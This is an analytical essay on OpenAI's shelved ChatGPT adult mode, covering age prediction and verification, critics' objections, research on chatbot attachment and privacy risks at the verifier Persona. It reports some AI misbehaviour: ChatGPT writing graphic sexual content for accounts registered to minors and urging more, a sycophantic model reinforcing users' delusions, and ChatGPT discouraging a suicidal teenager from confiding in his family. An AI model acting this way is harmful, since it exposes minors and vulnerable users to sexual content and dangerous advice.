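In the BBC's *ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for verified adults, says OpenAI boss*, Jenny Kim, a partner at the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, asked how OpenAI would keep children out of the adult parts of ChatGPT. The California state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan complained about the timing of OpenAI's announcement. According to her office's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), it came less than 24 hours after the tech industry successfully lobbied against AB 1064, a bill to keep chatbots from giving children erotica.

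The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) wanted OpenAI to drop the plan. NCOSE (2025) said the company lacked "credible safeguards", but it called age verification a good step and objected mainly to the harm it expected for adults. Two weeks later, in *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025), NCOSE asked OpenAI to follow Character.AI, a companion chatbot company that had promised to bar under-18s from open-ended chat. Character.AI planned to enforce the ban with age assurance, and NCOSE conceded that nobody yet knew how well it would work. NCOSE's own proposal therefore also depends on an age check, though a minor who got past it would reach an ordinary chatbot, which is less serious than reaching an erotic one.

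The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* instead concluded from the announcement that chatbots urgently needed age checks that work at scale.

Members of Congress focused more on the wider issue of chatbots and children than on the adult mode. Senator Cassidy (2025) had written to OpenAI asking whether it had any age-verification tools in place before people could use ChatGPT. He requested an answer by October 15, the day after Altman's post. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) noted that another senator, Josh Hawley, was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors. That bill, the GUARD Act, would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Josh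 Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), after OpenAI had shelved the adult mode.

Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide, had testified to the senators that a Character.AI chatbot drew him into explicit, sexualised conversations. Roytburg reports that she and another mother urged Congress to restrict sexually explicit AI systems. Their testimony concerned other companies' products, but it explains why critics worried about chatbots drawing teenagers into sexual conversations as well as about teenagers reading explicit stories.

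### Ryan Beiermeister's opposition and dismissal

OpenAI's Expert Council warned that minors would find ways into adult mode. Sherwood News, citing The Wall Street Journal, described alarm within the company that its imperfect age system would let them through. The most senior known critic on the staff was Ryan Beiermeister, vice president of product policy, whose team wrote the usage rules and safeguards for OpenAI's products. She had previously worked at Meta and spent seven years at Palantir, according to TechSpot.

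The Wall Street Journal reported on February 10, 2026, that OpenAI had fired Beiermeister. According to the newspaper's sources, as summarised in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, she had told colleagues that she opposed the adult mode. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation content were too weak and that the company could not keep adult content from teenagers well enough. The last two are separate problems, since ChatGPT must not produce child-exploitation content for anyone, whereas adult content is acceptable for adults.

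OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January, citing alleged sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She had been on leave beforehand. Beiermeister told The Wall Street Journal, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* quotes OpenAI's reply that she had "made valuable contributions" and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

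Some commentators assumed anyway that her warning and her firing were connected. Demand Progress' *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026) said that OpenAI had fired her "after she warned" about the mode, under a heading about companies dismissing safety warnings. Landymore hinted at another explanation by pointing out that she had started a mentoring programme for women at OpenAI, but he gave no evidence that the allegation was related to the programme. The order of events is consistent with both retaliation and OpenAI's account, and none of these reports contains the evidence to decide between them.

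Her objection doesn't depend on why she lost her job. One reason to take it seriously is that she was well placed to judge the safeguards, but the reports quote her directly only on the allegation. Unnamed sources relayed her view of the age gate without the tests or figures that led her to it.

### How minors could end up on the adult side

Nolan reports that when Fortune asked OpenAI about such worries in October 2025, the company pointed to its cautious rule for doubtful cases. That rule doesn't cover a minor's account that the model classifies as an adult's with high confidence.

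The clearest example of a minor the model could miss is a 17-year-old who uses ChatGPT as adults do. She may have a job, be active late in the evening and ask about rent and used cars. Her habits won't change when she turns 18, so a model that predicts age from habits will struggle to tell which side of 18 she is on. OpenAI could lower the threshold to catch more 17-year-olds, but it would then also restrict many 18- and 19-year-olds. An ID check handles this case much better because it gives an exact date of birth. A selfie alone helps less because people look much the same just before and after they turn 18.

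Shared family accounts are harder, because age prediction assigns one age to an account that several people use. If a mother asks about her mortgage in the morning and her son asks about his homework in the afternoon, classifying the account as either an adult's or a minor's will be wrong for one of them. If the mother verifies her age to lift the restrictions, her son gets the adult version too.

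Minors could also get through by borrowing an adult's account. Persona's check confirms that an adult was present at the time, but not who is using the account a month later. OpenAI could ask for a new selfie every time someone opened the adult mode, but that would be more intrusive and tedious for adults.

New accounts give the age prediction model little data, but this gap would have been the easiest to close. OpenAI could have withheld adult mode until an account had some history or its owner had passed an age check, and adults would have lost little by waiting.

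Requiring everyone to verify would therefore have stopped most minors with new accounts and, where Persona asked for an ID, most 17-year-olds. It would have done much less about sharing and borrowing. A gate based on prediction alone would have been vulnerable to all of these failures. It is not known how common each one is, and the reported miss rate of about 12 percent is not broken down by type of failure.

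### The April 2025 bug

Knowing a user's correct age does not guarantee that ChatGPT will respond appropriately. In April 2025, six months before Altman's announcement, the technology site TechCrunch tested ChatGPT accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. AIChief's *OpenAI Rushes to Fix ChatGPT Bug Allowing Minors Access to Erotica* (2025) reports that the chatbot wrote graphic sexual content for these accounts, and Villpress' *OpenAI Addresses Bug Allowing Minors to Generate Explicit Content in ChatGPT* adds that it sometimes encouraged the supposed teenagers to ask for more explicit material.

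OpenAI confirmed the problem and called it a bug. It said its policies did not allow such replies to users under 18 and that it was "actively deploying a fix". A spokesperson added that protecting younger users was a top priority and that the guidelines restricted sensitive material to contexts such as science and news.

The accounts in TechCrunch's test already had a minor's age on record, so OpenAI did not have to guess it. The failure was in ChatGPT's replies. Once OpenAI has classed an account as a minor's, ChatGPT still has to withhold explicit material in every reply. Training and filters make an explicit reply unlikely but not impossible, and a change made to the model for another reason can make one more likely again. OpenAI had relaxed its written rules on sexual content two months before the test, so such a side effect is plausible, though the timing doesn't prove it.

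Common Sense Media, a group that rates technology for families, found in its risk assessment that ChatGPT had better safety features for teenagers than before but still had "critical gaps". It also found that AI becomes less safe as conversations go on, which adds to the difficulty because erotic role play can go on for a long time.

In April 2025, ChatGPT was not supposed to write erotica on request for anyone, so the bug broke the general rule as well as the protection for minors. An adult mode would have removed the general rule for some accounts, and ChatGPT would have had to write an explicit scene for one user and refuse the same scene to another, depending on the account's age category. If the system had failed to pass on or apply that category correctly, a known minor could have received the explicit scene.

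The test shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does. It also predates the age-prediction model and OpenAI's later tests of GPT-5.2, in which the protections for known minors worked.

### What a defender of the mode can reply

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that no age-prediction system is completely foolproof, which concedes that some minors would get through. Someone can accept this and still support adult mode, because the harm depends on how many minors would get in and how much worse off they would be than without the mode.

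Explicit stories are easy to find elsewhere, and minors have been finding erotica online "since the dawn of the internet", according to a Mashable article on the April bug, which the blogger beingsalikofficial (2025) reposted as *OpenAI is fixing a bug that may have let kids talk dirty*. By October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI already offered a highly sexualised companion in its Grok chatbot. The BBC reports that Britain's Online Safety Act requires age checks for pornographic images but not for written erotica. If a determined 16-year-old can read explicit fiction on another site, keeping him away from ChatGPT's erotica protects him very little.

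This reply works better for stories than for conversations. Cuban said his complaint was "not about porn" but about children forming relationships with a chatbot that could go in very personal directions. A story on a website does not answer the reader or remember what he said yesterday. Other companion chatbots do, and half of all teenagers use AI companions regularly, according to a Common Sense Media report that Roytburg cites. But minors could lose access to some of these, for example if Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors works. The reply also assumes that teenagers go looking for erotic chatbots. A teenager who opened ChatGPT for homework might never have searched for one, but would have had one in the same app if the model misclassified him as an adult.

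The second reply is a comparison with other things that only adults may have. Altman's example was R-rated films, and Newsio (2025) quotes him as wanting "to do a similar thing here". Alcohol is an even better example, because some teenagers get it from older friends or their parents' cupboards, yet most countries still let adults buy it. Most people want shops to check ages properly but don't demand that the checks never fail. If adults could have only what no minor could ever get, nearly everything that society reserves for adults would be banned.

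That is a good answer to anyone who says that one teenager getting through is enough to condemn the mode, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's gate would have been good enough. A shop assistant who misjudges a customer's age sells one bottle, and the next assistant may refuse. If ChatGPT misjudges a user's age, the error can affect every conversation for months. Parents may also notice a bottle, but private chats are hard for them to monitor. And ChatGPT has so many users that even a small error rate would let through a large number of children. The comparison would be more convincing if OpenAI had named a miss rate it considered acceptable and published its results.

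The third reply is that sorting users by age protects minors whether or not an adult mode exists. OpenAI has since shelved the mode but kept the sorting, which now places users in ChatGPT for Teens, as Canadian Lawyer's *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* reports. How much the sorting protects minors depends on the version they are given. When OpenAI announced its plans for teenagers in September 2025, Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2025) objected that calling something a teen version does not make it safe.

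But this is a reason to have age prediction, not to add erotica, which would have made each failure to identify a minor more harmful.

A defender of the mode could still argue that it would have helped minors indirectly, by giving OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its age prediction. Simo's decision to hold the launch until the model improved gives this argument some support. But the same commercial interest could also have led OpenAI to choose a threshold that restricted fewer adults and let in more minors.

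## The objection that an age gate does not protect adults

Even a perfectly accurate age gate would allow a lonely 40-year-old to spend every evening in a sexual relationship with ChatGPT. He might come to depend on it and let his friendships lapse.

The objection rests on the claims that some adults become dependent on chatbots and that sexual intimacy makes dependence more likely or more severe. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. Some OpenAI staff feared the second was true years before Altman's announcement, but researchers have hardly tested it.

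### Why OpenAI banned erotica in 2021

OpenAI faced the problem before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 its language model powered Replika, an app for creating AI friends. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that many users fell in love with their Replikas and that sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

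OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to let Replika use the model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought this was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Replika and OpenAI eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team that spring, described another source of the ban in a New York Times essay in late October 2025. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *Moral hazard*. A customer had built a text role-playing game on OpenAI's model, and its stories often turned into sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abductions. Sometimes the AI started these fantasies. One analysis found that more than 30 percent of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". Adler wrote that "Erotica itself wasn't the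 problem" and blamed users' intense attachments to chatbots, which he thought could make volatile sexual exchanges dangerous for people with mental health problems.

Adler asked OpenAI to prove that things had changed, not to keep the ban forever. He thought Altman had offered little evidence for his claim, quoted by Futurism, that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". In spring 2025, OpenAI had released a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions, and the company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Adler wrote that such a test costs less than $10 in computing power.

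He wanted OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other kinds of safety data. OpenAI had released some figures that week on suicidal thoughts and psychosis among its users, but no earlier figures, so nobody outside the company could tell whether these problems had become less common.

### The Expert Council's meeting in January 2026

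OpenAI announced its Expert Council on October 14, 2025, hours before Altman's post about erotica. The company told The New York Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, so the advisers got the question only after Altman had promised the feature.

Most of the eight members study technology and mental health. David Mohr of Northwestern University works on digital treatment for depression and anxiety, and Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech studies how online technologies shape mental health. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary designs digital games for mental health, and Andrew Przybylski is a professor of human behaviour and technology. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli study children and technology, and Robert Ross began his career as a paediatrician. The eighth, Sara Johansen, is now OpenAI's head of product policy on mental health and well-being. By June 2026, OpenAI's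 *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) no longer listed Johansen or Przybylski, which left six members.

None of those six biographies mentions research on sexuality. An October 2025 news report was titled *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The council also had no power to block a product. When OpenAI announced the council, it wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

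*OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a March Wall Street Journal report, describes how OpenAI briefed the council on the adult mode in January 2026. OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns. They opposed the plan unanimously, warning of the risk to minors and that AI-written erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

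That warning was conditional. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, the member was describing what might happen to vulnerable users "without major updates to ChatGPT". The member presumably feared that someone would come to trust the chatbot as a lover, and that it would then respond badly when he told it he wanted to die.

The press summaries don't identify the deaths the member had in mind, but several were public by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The best-known death was that of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork. ChatGPT sometimes suggested that he call a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. Adler's essay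 mentions a 35-year-old man who died after losing a ChatGPT persona he called his "beloved". His case is closer to the council's worry because an age gate would not have kept out an adult. But OpenAI did not allow erotica at the time, so these deaths are evidence about attachment and how ChatGPT handled people in crisis, and provide little evidence about sexual content.

OpenAI's own staff had related concerns, which The Decoder lists as compulsive use, a tendency toward increasingly extreme content, and the loss of real-world friendships and romances. The company was also struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes of non-consensual sex and child abuse. Adler's team had a similar problem with the role-playing game.

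### OpenAI's own trial with MIT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reported a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people, aged 40 on average, to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voice versions, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest.

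People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher for emotional dependence and compulsive use. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 compared with 0.03 for loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less lonely.

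The researchers did randomly assign what people talked about, and those results are less alarming. With time spent held constant, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but less dependent on the chatbot. That fits poorly with the idea that intimate talk alone causes dependence. However, the personal prompts were mild, such as reflecting on what one is grateful for, and the participants were not people looking for a romance. Almost 72 percent had never used a companion chatbot, and OpenAI's accompanying paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that they received $100 each for finishing.

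The findings had little immediate effect at OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people there thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The study's researchers had suggested nudging users to take breaks during very long sessions, but OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of serious harm.

### Later experiments on warmth and attachment

A larger British experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) changed the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to control how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. At the lowest setting it was cold and formal, and at the highest it joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings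 and had them chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about personal matters and others about politics.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Attachment grew as this gap narrowed. The warmer versions left people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and increased their wish for future AI companionship by about as much. Moderate warmth had the largest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

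Kirk and colleagues found that 23 percent of participants wanted the AI more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they regard as an early sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. The study assigned versions at random, so the warmth of the model caused these differences. But the pattern comes from people's ratings over a single month and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

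The warmer versions made no measurable difference to emotional or social health after four weeks. People who had talked about personal matters ended slightly worse off emotionally than those who had talked about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who chatted only once suggests that the political conversations did some good rather than that the personal ones did harm, but this comparison was not randomised.

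*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a smaller trial in which people either chatted with Replika, a real companion app, or played word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results for the 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a modest effect, or a severe one in a handful of people, but its results count against treating every companion chatbot as addictive.

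Some earlier evidence was more favourable. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion chatbot on each of seven days, though the effect was only 0.20 standard deviations in one comparison. Loneliness also fell in the control group, which suggests that the daily check-ins themselves caused some of the reduction.

### Adults who already have AI partners

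None of these experiments recruited people who had chosen an AI lover. Studies of such people are much less able to separate cause from correlation.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48), and the gap was wider among intensive users, even though intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. Zhang and colleagues note that unhappy people may be more likely to seek a chatbot's company. They also found that people with fewer close friends and relatives turned to chatbots for companionship more often, and found no evidence that this made up for having fewer close relationships.

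Online posts suggest milder effects. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Dependence or addiction came up in 9.5 percent of the posts and confusion about reality in 4.6 percent, while 71 percent mentioned no harm. Only 1.1 percent described replacing human relationships with an AI one, the outcome OpenAI's staff feared. These are shares of posts, not people, and a forum for enthusiasts probably attracts few of those who quit in distress.

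In interviews for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), 30 people in romantic relationships with AI described good, neutral and bad outcomes from the same systems, which seemed to intensify whatever state each person was already in. If that is right, adult mode could be harmless for most adults and still dangerous for someone who was already desperate, so average outcomes may be a poor guide to its risks.

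Even a perfect age gate would also have admitted users as soon as they turned 18, which is an awkward age to gain access. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a diary and interview study of 16 young adults with present or past AI partners, notes that young adults are the heaviest users of AI companions and have an especially strong drive to form romantic attachments.

### The missing test of erotic chat

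No trial described here compared erotic conversation with ordinary conversation. The MIT and British experiments had no erotic condition, and the Replika trial compared the whole app with word games. Zhang and colleagues found romantic or intimate role play in 68 percent of the chat sessions users shared with them, but they did not separate its effects from those of companionship.

The closest evidence comes from people who say they are addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analysed their accounts and found that sexual use of chatbots can be compulsive. People got hooked because they could have exactly the content they wanted and could explore material they feared others would find unacceptable. This supports the staff's concern about compulsive use and makes escalation toward extreme content easier to imagine. But the study did not treat sexual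 use as a separate type of addiction, since it could occur within several patterns of use. Accounts by people who consider themselves addicted also cannot show how many other users come to no harm.

So the council's warning goes beyond the research. There is good evidence that warm chatbots increase attachment, but the idea that sex would increase it further is a reasonable guess. A trial could test this by letting some consenting adults use erotic chat and comparing their dependence with that of a group without it.

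### OpenAI's evidence that it had reduced the risk

A defender of the mode can answer that most adults are not in danger, and OpenAI's figures support this. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) that 0.15 percent of weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

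Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because perhaps 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. The two estimates measure different things, since many people prone to delusions never have a crisis. OpenAI also measured users' attachment to ChatGPT while it was supposed to refuse erotica. An adult mode might have attracted lonelier users or made existing users more attached.

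OpenAI published these figures 13 days after Altman claimed to have mitigated the problems. The company reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesired replies by 65 to 80 percent across several kinds of mental health conversation, with the largest reduction in conversations about emotional reliance. In difficult test conversations of that kind, clinicians counted 42 percent fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, and automated scoring rated 97 percent of its replies acceptable, up from 50 percent for the previous GPT-5.

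These are substantial improvements in the chatbot's replies, but OpenAI did not report whether users became less dependent or had fewer crises. It also wrote its own standards for a good reply, although with advice from more than 170 clinicians, who agreed with each other on 71 to 77 percent of ratings. It published no results for erotic conversations, where a safe reply may be harder to define. For example, OpenAI teaches ChatGPT to encourage real-world connection when a user prefers the chatbot to people, but ChatGPT would have to break character to do that during sexual role play.

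Outsiders also found GPT-5 safer. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, praised its advice to people with specific conditions but said it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab that had worked on the 2025 trial also found a significant improvement, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Responding well to those users was one of the more important requirements for an erotic mode.

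### Limits based on distress

If age is the wrong test, OpenAI could restrict people who show signs of trouble and leave other adults alone. Altman's promise to treat users in crisis differently suggests this approach. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman wanted ChatGPT to help everyone else pursue their long-term goals "without being paternalistic".

The approach addresses the objection better than an age gate does, but the people it has to find are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of strongly attached users and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 150 of every 100,000 users are strongly attached. The detector would find 135 of them and wrongly flag roughly 1,000 others. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of unsafe conversations.

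A false alarm matters little if ChatGPT only suggests a break, but more if it ends a relationship the user values. Ending the relationship can hurt the user even when the alarm is correct. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users mourned lost friendships and romances, and Nolan reports that almost 6,000 people signed one petition to keep the model. Detection also tends to come late, because the signs appear once someone is attached.

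OpenAI could avoid some of this by restricting adult mode for all users. In the British trial, attachment depended on how strongly the chatbot acted as if it wanted a relationship. ChatGPT could write an explicit story without claiming to love or miss the user, though this would suit novelists better than people who want a chatbot lover.

It might also have satisfied OpenAI less. In October 2025, the month Altman announced erotica, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

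## The objection that adults pay too much to prove their age

Some adults object to being sorted by age at all. Someone who never wanted erotica can be placed in the teen experience by mistake, and to leave it she has to show a selfie or an ID to Persona, a company she didn't choose. OpenAI also guesses the ages of people it classifies correctly, partly from what they talk about. An adult mode would have gone further by requiring people to prove their age before writing some of their most private text.

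Altman conceded part of the objection in September 2025, when he called ID checks a privacy compromise. Whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on what happens to the data and whether adults could prove their age while disclosing less.

### Adults in the teen experience

During the rollout in January 2026, TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers were stuck in the teen version, and that the problem had continued since OpenAI began testing. Two months earlier, PiunikaWeb (2025) had published a screenshot of OpenAI's email about teen protections and explained how wrongly flagged users could verify their age. TechRadar suspected that late-night use, a new account or an interest in teenage topics could cause the system to mistake adults for teens, even if they were long-standing subscribers to the expensive Pro plan.

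Some users objected more to the age check than to being mistaken for minors. One Reddit user quoted by TechRadar understood the reason for the checks but wanted "a less invasive way", and threatened to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Another called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies". Others suspected that OpenAI was preparing to identify everyone, or that it would train models on their photos, which the company denies.

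None of the quoted users said that ChatGPT had misclassified them, and TechRadar gave no count of misclassified users. YouTube's similar system had already caught "countless" adults, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), but that word doesn't give a number either. People complain only when a system gets their age wrong, so complaints show that errors happen but not how common they are.

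Most misclassified adults lose fairly little today, because the adult version doesn't include erotica either. A novelist might lose help with a violent scene or a romantic role play. An adult mode would have widened the gap between the two versions, so a misclassified adult would have lost more and had a stronger reason to hand over an ID. Adults whose accounts are not eligible for verification also lose more, since they have no direct way to correct the error.

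### Guessing age from conversations

OpenAI's age prediction may use the general topics of a user's conversations. OpenAI already has those conversations, but it is using them to draw a conclusion about the user that she didn't ask for. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash or a divorce may not expect the question to be used to estimate her age.

The only sure way for an adult to stop the predictions is to verify her age with Persona, so she has to accept either prediction or verification. OpenAI also gives an email address for objecting to the use of personal data in age prediction, but it doesn't promise that an objection will stop that use.

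Adults who want to stay anonymous can use ChatGPT without logging in, which avoids building up a history, but they get a more restricted version. OpenAI says in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026) that it gives logged-out users a more protective version because it may not know their age.

### Uploading an ID and showing one at the door

Altman compared erotica on ChatGPT to R-rated films. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group that opposes all laws requiring age checks, rejects such comparisons. A cashier glances at an ID and hands it back, and rarely asks for one from a customer who is clearly middle-aged. Online, people have to upload their ID and trust every company that handles it, according to EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* (2026).

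EFF's guide is about legal mandates, and part of its argument doesn't apply to ChatGPT. Age prediction works somewhat like the cashier, since most people don't have to prove their age. An adult mode open only to verified adults would have lost that advantage, because a 60-year-old would have needed the same check as a 19-year-old.

Users also can't choose the company that checks their age. PC Gamer's *The UK's new age verification is a privacy nightmare* points out that the website picks it, even though Ofcom, the British regulator, tells people to be careful about whom they give personal information. OpenAI has changed companies before. In October 2025, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reported that it was using Yoti. According to EFF, security researchers had found many trackers on Yoti's app and website, which could let data brokers learn that someone was verifying their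 age.

### What researchers found at Persona

On February 16, 2026, three security researchers reported finding 2,456 readable source files on a Persona test site. The files contained the code for the browser part of Persona's software. Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* that the code covered 269 kinds of check, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage.

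The files contained no customer data, according to Persona's director of security. Harris (2026) explained in *Post-incident review* that browsers download this code anyway, in a less readable form, and that an engineer had left the readable version on a test site. Persona took the site down within an hour of learning about the report. Harris blamed an unclear policy and weak controls on test sites. These are real failings at a company that handles passports, but leaking the passports would have been much more serious.

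The code raised a bigger question about which of the 269 checks Persona runs on ChatGPT users. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) includes a later correction from Persona saying that no customer uses all of them. Celeste, one of the researchers, asked Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, more detailed questions and published his emails in full. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, Celeste (2026) asked in particular about a Persona service named "openai-watchlistdb", which public certificate records trace back to November 2023.

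Song replied that the service checks names, birth dates and countries against public sanctions lists, stores nothing and doesn't process faces. He wrote that Persona sends no data from its work for OpenAI to the American or Canadian financial-crime agencies. If he is right, the service doesn't check the selfies of adults trying to leave the teen experience against a watchlist. Celeste recorded the answers as unverified, because outsiders can't inspect the service. By the end of the exchange, Song had fully answered six of the researchers' 18 questions. He had not said whether law enforcement can obtain data about people who fail a screening, or what makes Persona's software flag a selfie as a "suspicious entity".

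Much of the public anger was about Peter Thiel, who co-founded the surveillance company Palantir and whose venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in Persona. Persona's chief operating officer said Thiel has no role in the company, according to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*. The investment is weak evidence of how Persona handles selfies.

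The chat platform Discord stopped working with Persona that month, but both companies told Gioino that their trial had ended before the exposed code files were discovered. Persona kept other large clients, including the game platform Roblox and the scooter company Lime, and also handles identity checks for LinkedIn.

A leak at another of Discord's suppliers is a more worrying precedent. In 2025 hackers obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 Discord users from 5CA, a customer-service company. Biometric Update reports that users had submitted the IDs to appeal decisions about their age. A misclassified adult on ChatGPT would submit one for much the same reason. The leak did not involve Persona, but it shows that IDs can leak from a customer-service company as well as from the company that checks them.

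### OpenAI's assurances and what users can check

OpenAI replies that most people never have to verify their age, that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days, and that OpenAI never receives either.

Users can see whether OpenAI has asked them for proof of age, but the company has not said how many people it asks. Its system lets adults in by default, so it is plausible that most are never asked. This part of the reply to the objection would have been much weaker for an adult mode that required everyone to verify their age.

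Nobody outside the companies can confirm the deletion. EFF argues that the same is true of online age checks in general, and that companies that promised to delete IDs have suffered breaches. The published retention periods also differ. PiunikaWeb reported in November 2025 that OpenAI promised immediate deletion, but OpenAI's help page now gives Persona up to seven days. Song told Celeste that Persona schedules deletion immediately after an age check, but also mentioned a one-year policy for OpenAI and a three-year limit for all customers. These statements could all be true if the one-year policy applies to other checks that Persona runs for OpenAI, but users have no way to check this.

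The seven-day promise also covers only the selfie and the ID. According to Malwarebytes, Persona can also collect and keep other data, including IP addresses, phone numbers and details that identify a person's device. It is unclear how much of this data Persona collects in a ChatGPT age check, or when Persona deletes it. Persona says that its customers control deletion, so OpenAI could presumably change the retention period.

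OpenAI promises that it never receives the image, which keeps two kinds of information apart. Persona learns who a user is and that she uses ChatGPT, while OpenAI knows what she writes. But this separation depends on the companies behaving well. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026), a technical assessment from Georgetown University, found that in the usual arrangement nothing technical stops the verifier and the website from matching a person's identity to her activity. Users cannot tell whether this is happening.

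Privacy matters more for erotica than for most other uses of ChatGPT. EFF warns that hackers could obtain a database linking IDs to people's use of adult content. OpenAI's arrangement would not by itself have created such a database, but OpenAI would have stored the erotic chats under accounts that often include an email address or payment details. A leak of those chats would have been dangerous even if nobody had uploaded an ID. Verification would have added a birth date to the account, and a second company would have known that the user had asked for a check. If people had verified mainly to use the adult mode, asking for a check would have suggested that the user wanted access to it.

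NYU Stern argues that attention from regulators and the press gives OpenAI good reason to protect this data, and more reason than smaller chatbot companies have. That is a fair point, but someone still needs to check that OpenAI does protect it. NYU Stern also called for outside audits of OpenAI's age prediction, and the auditors could also check whether it deletes the data.

### Who bears most of the burden

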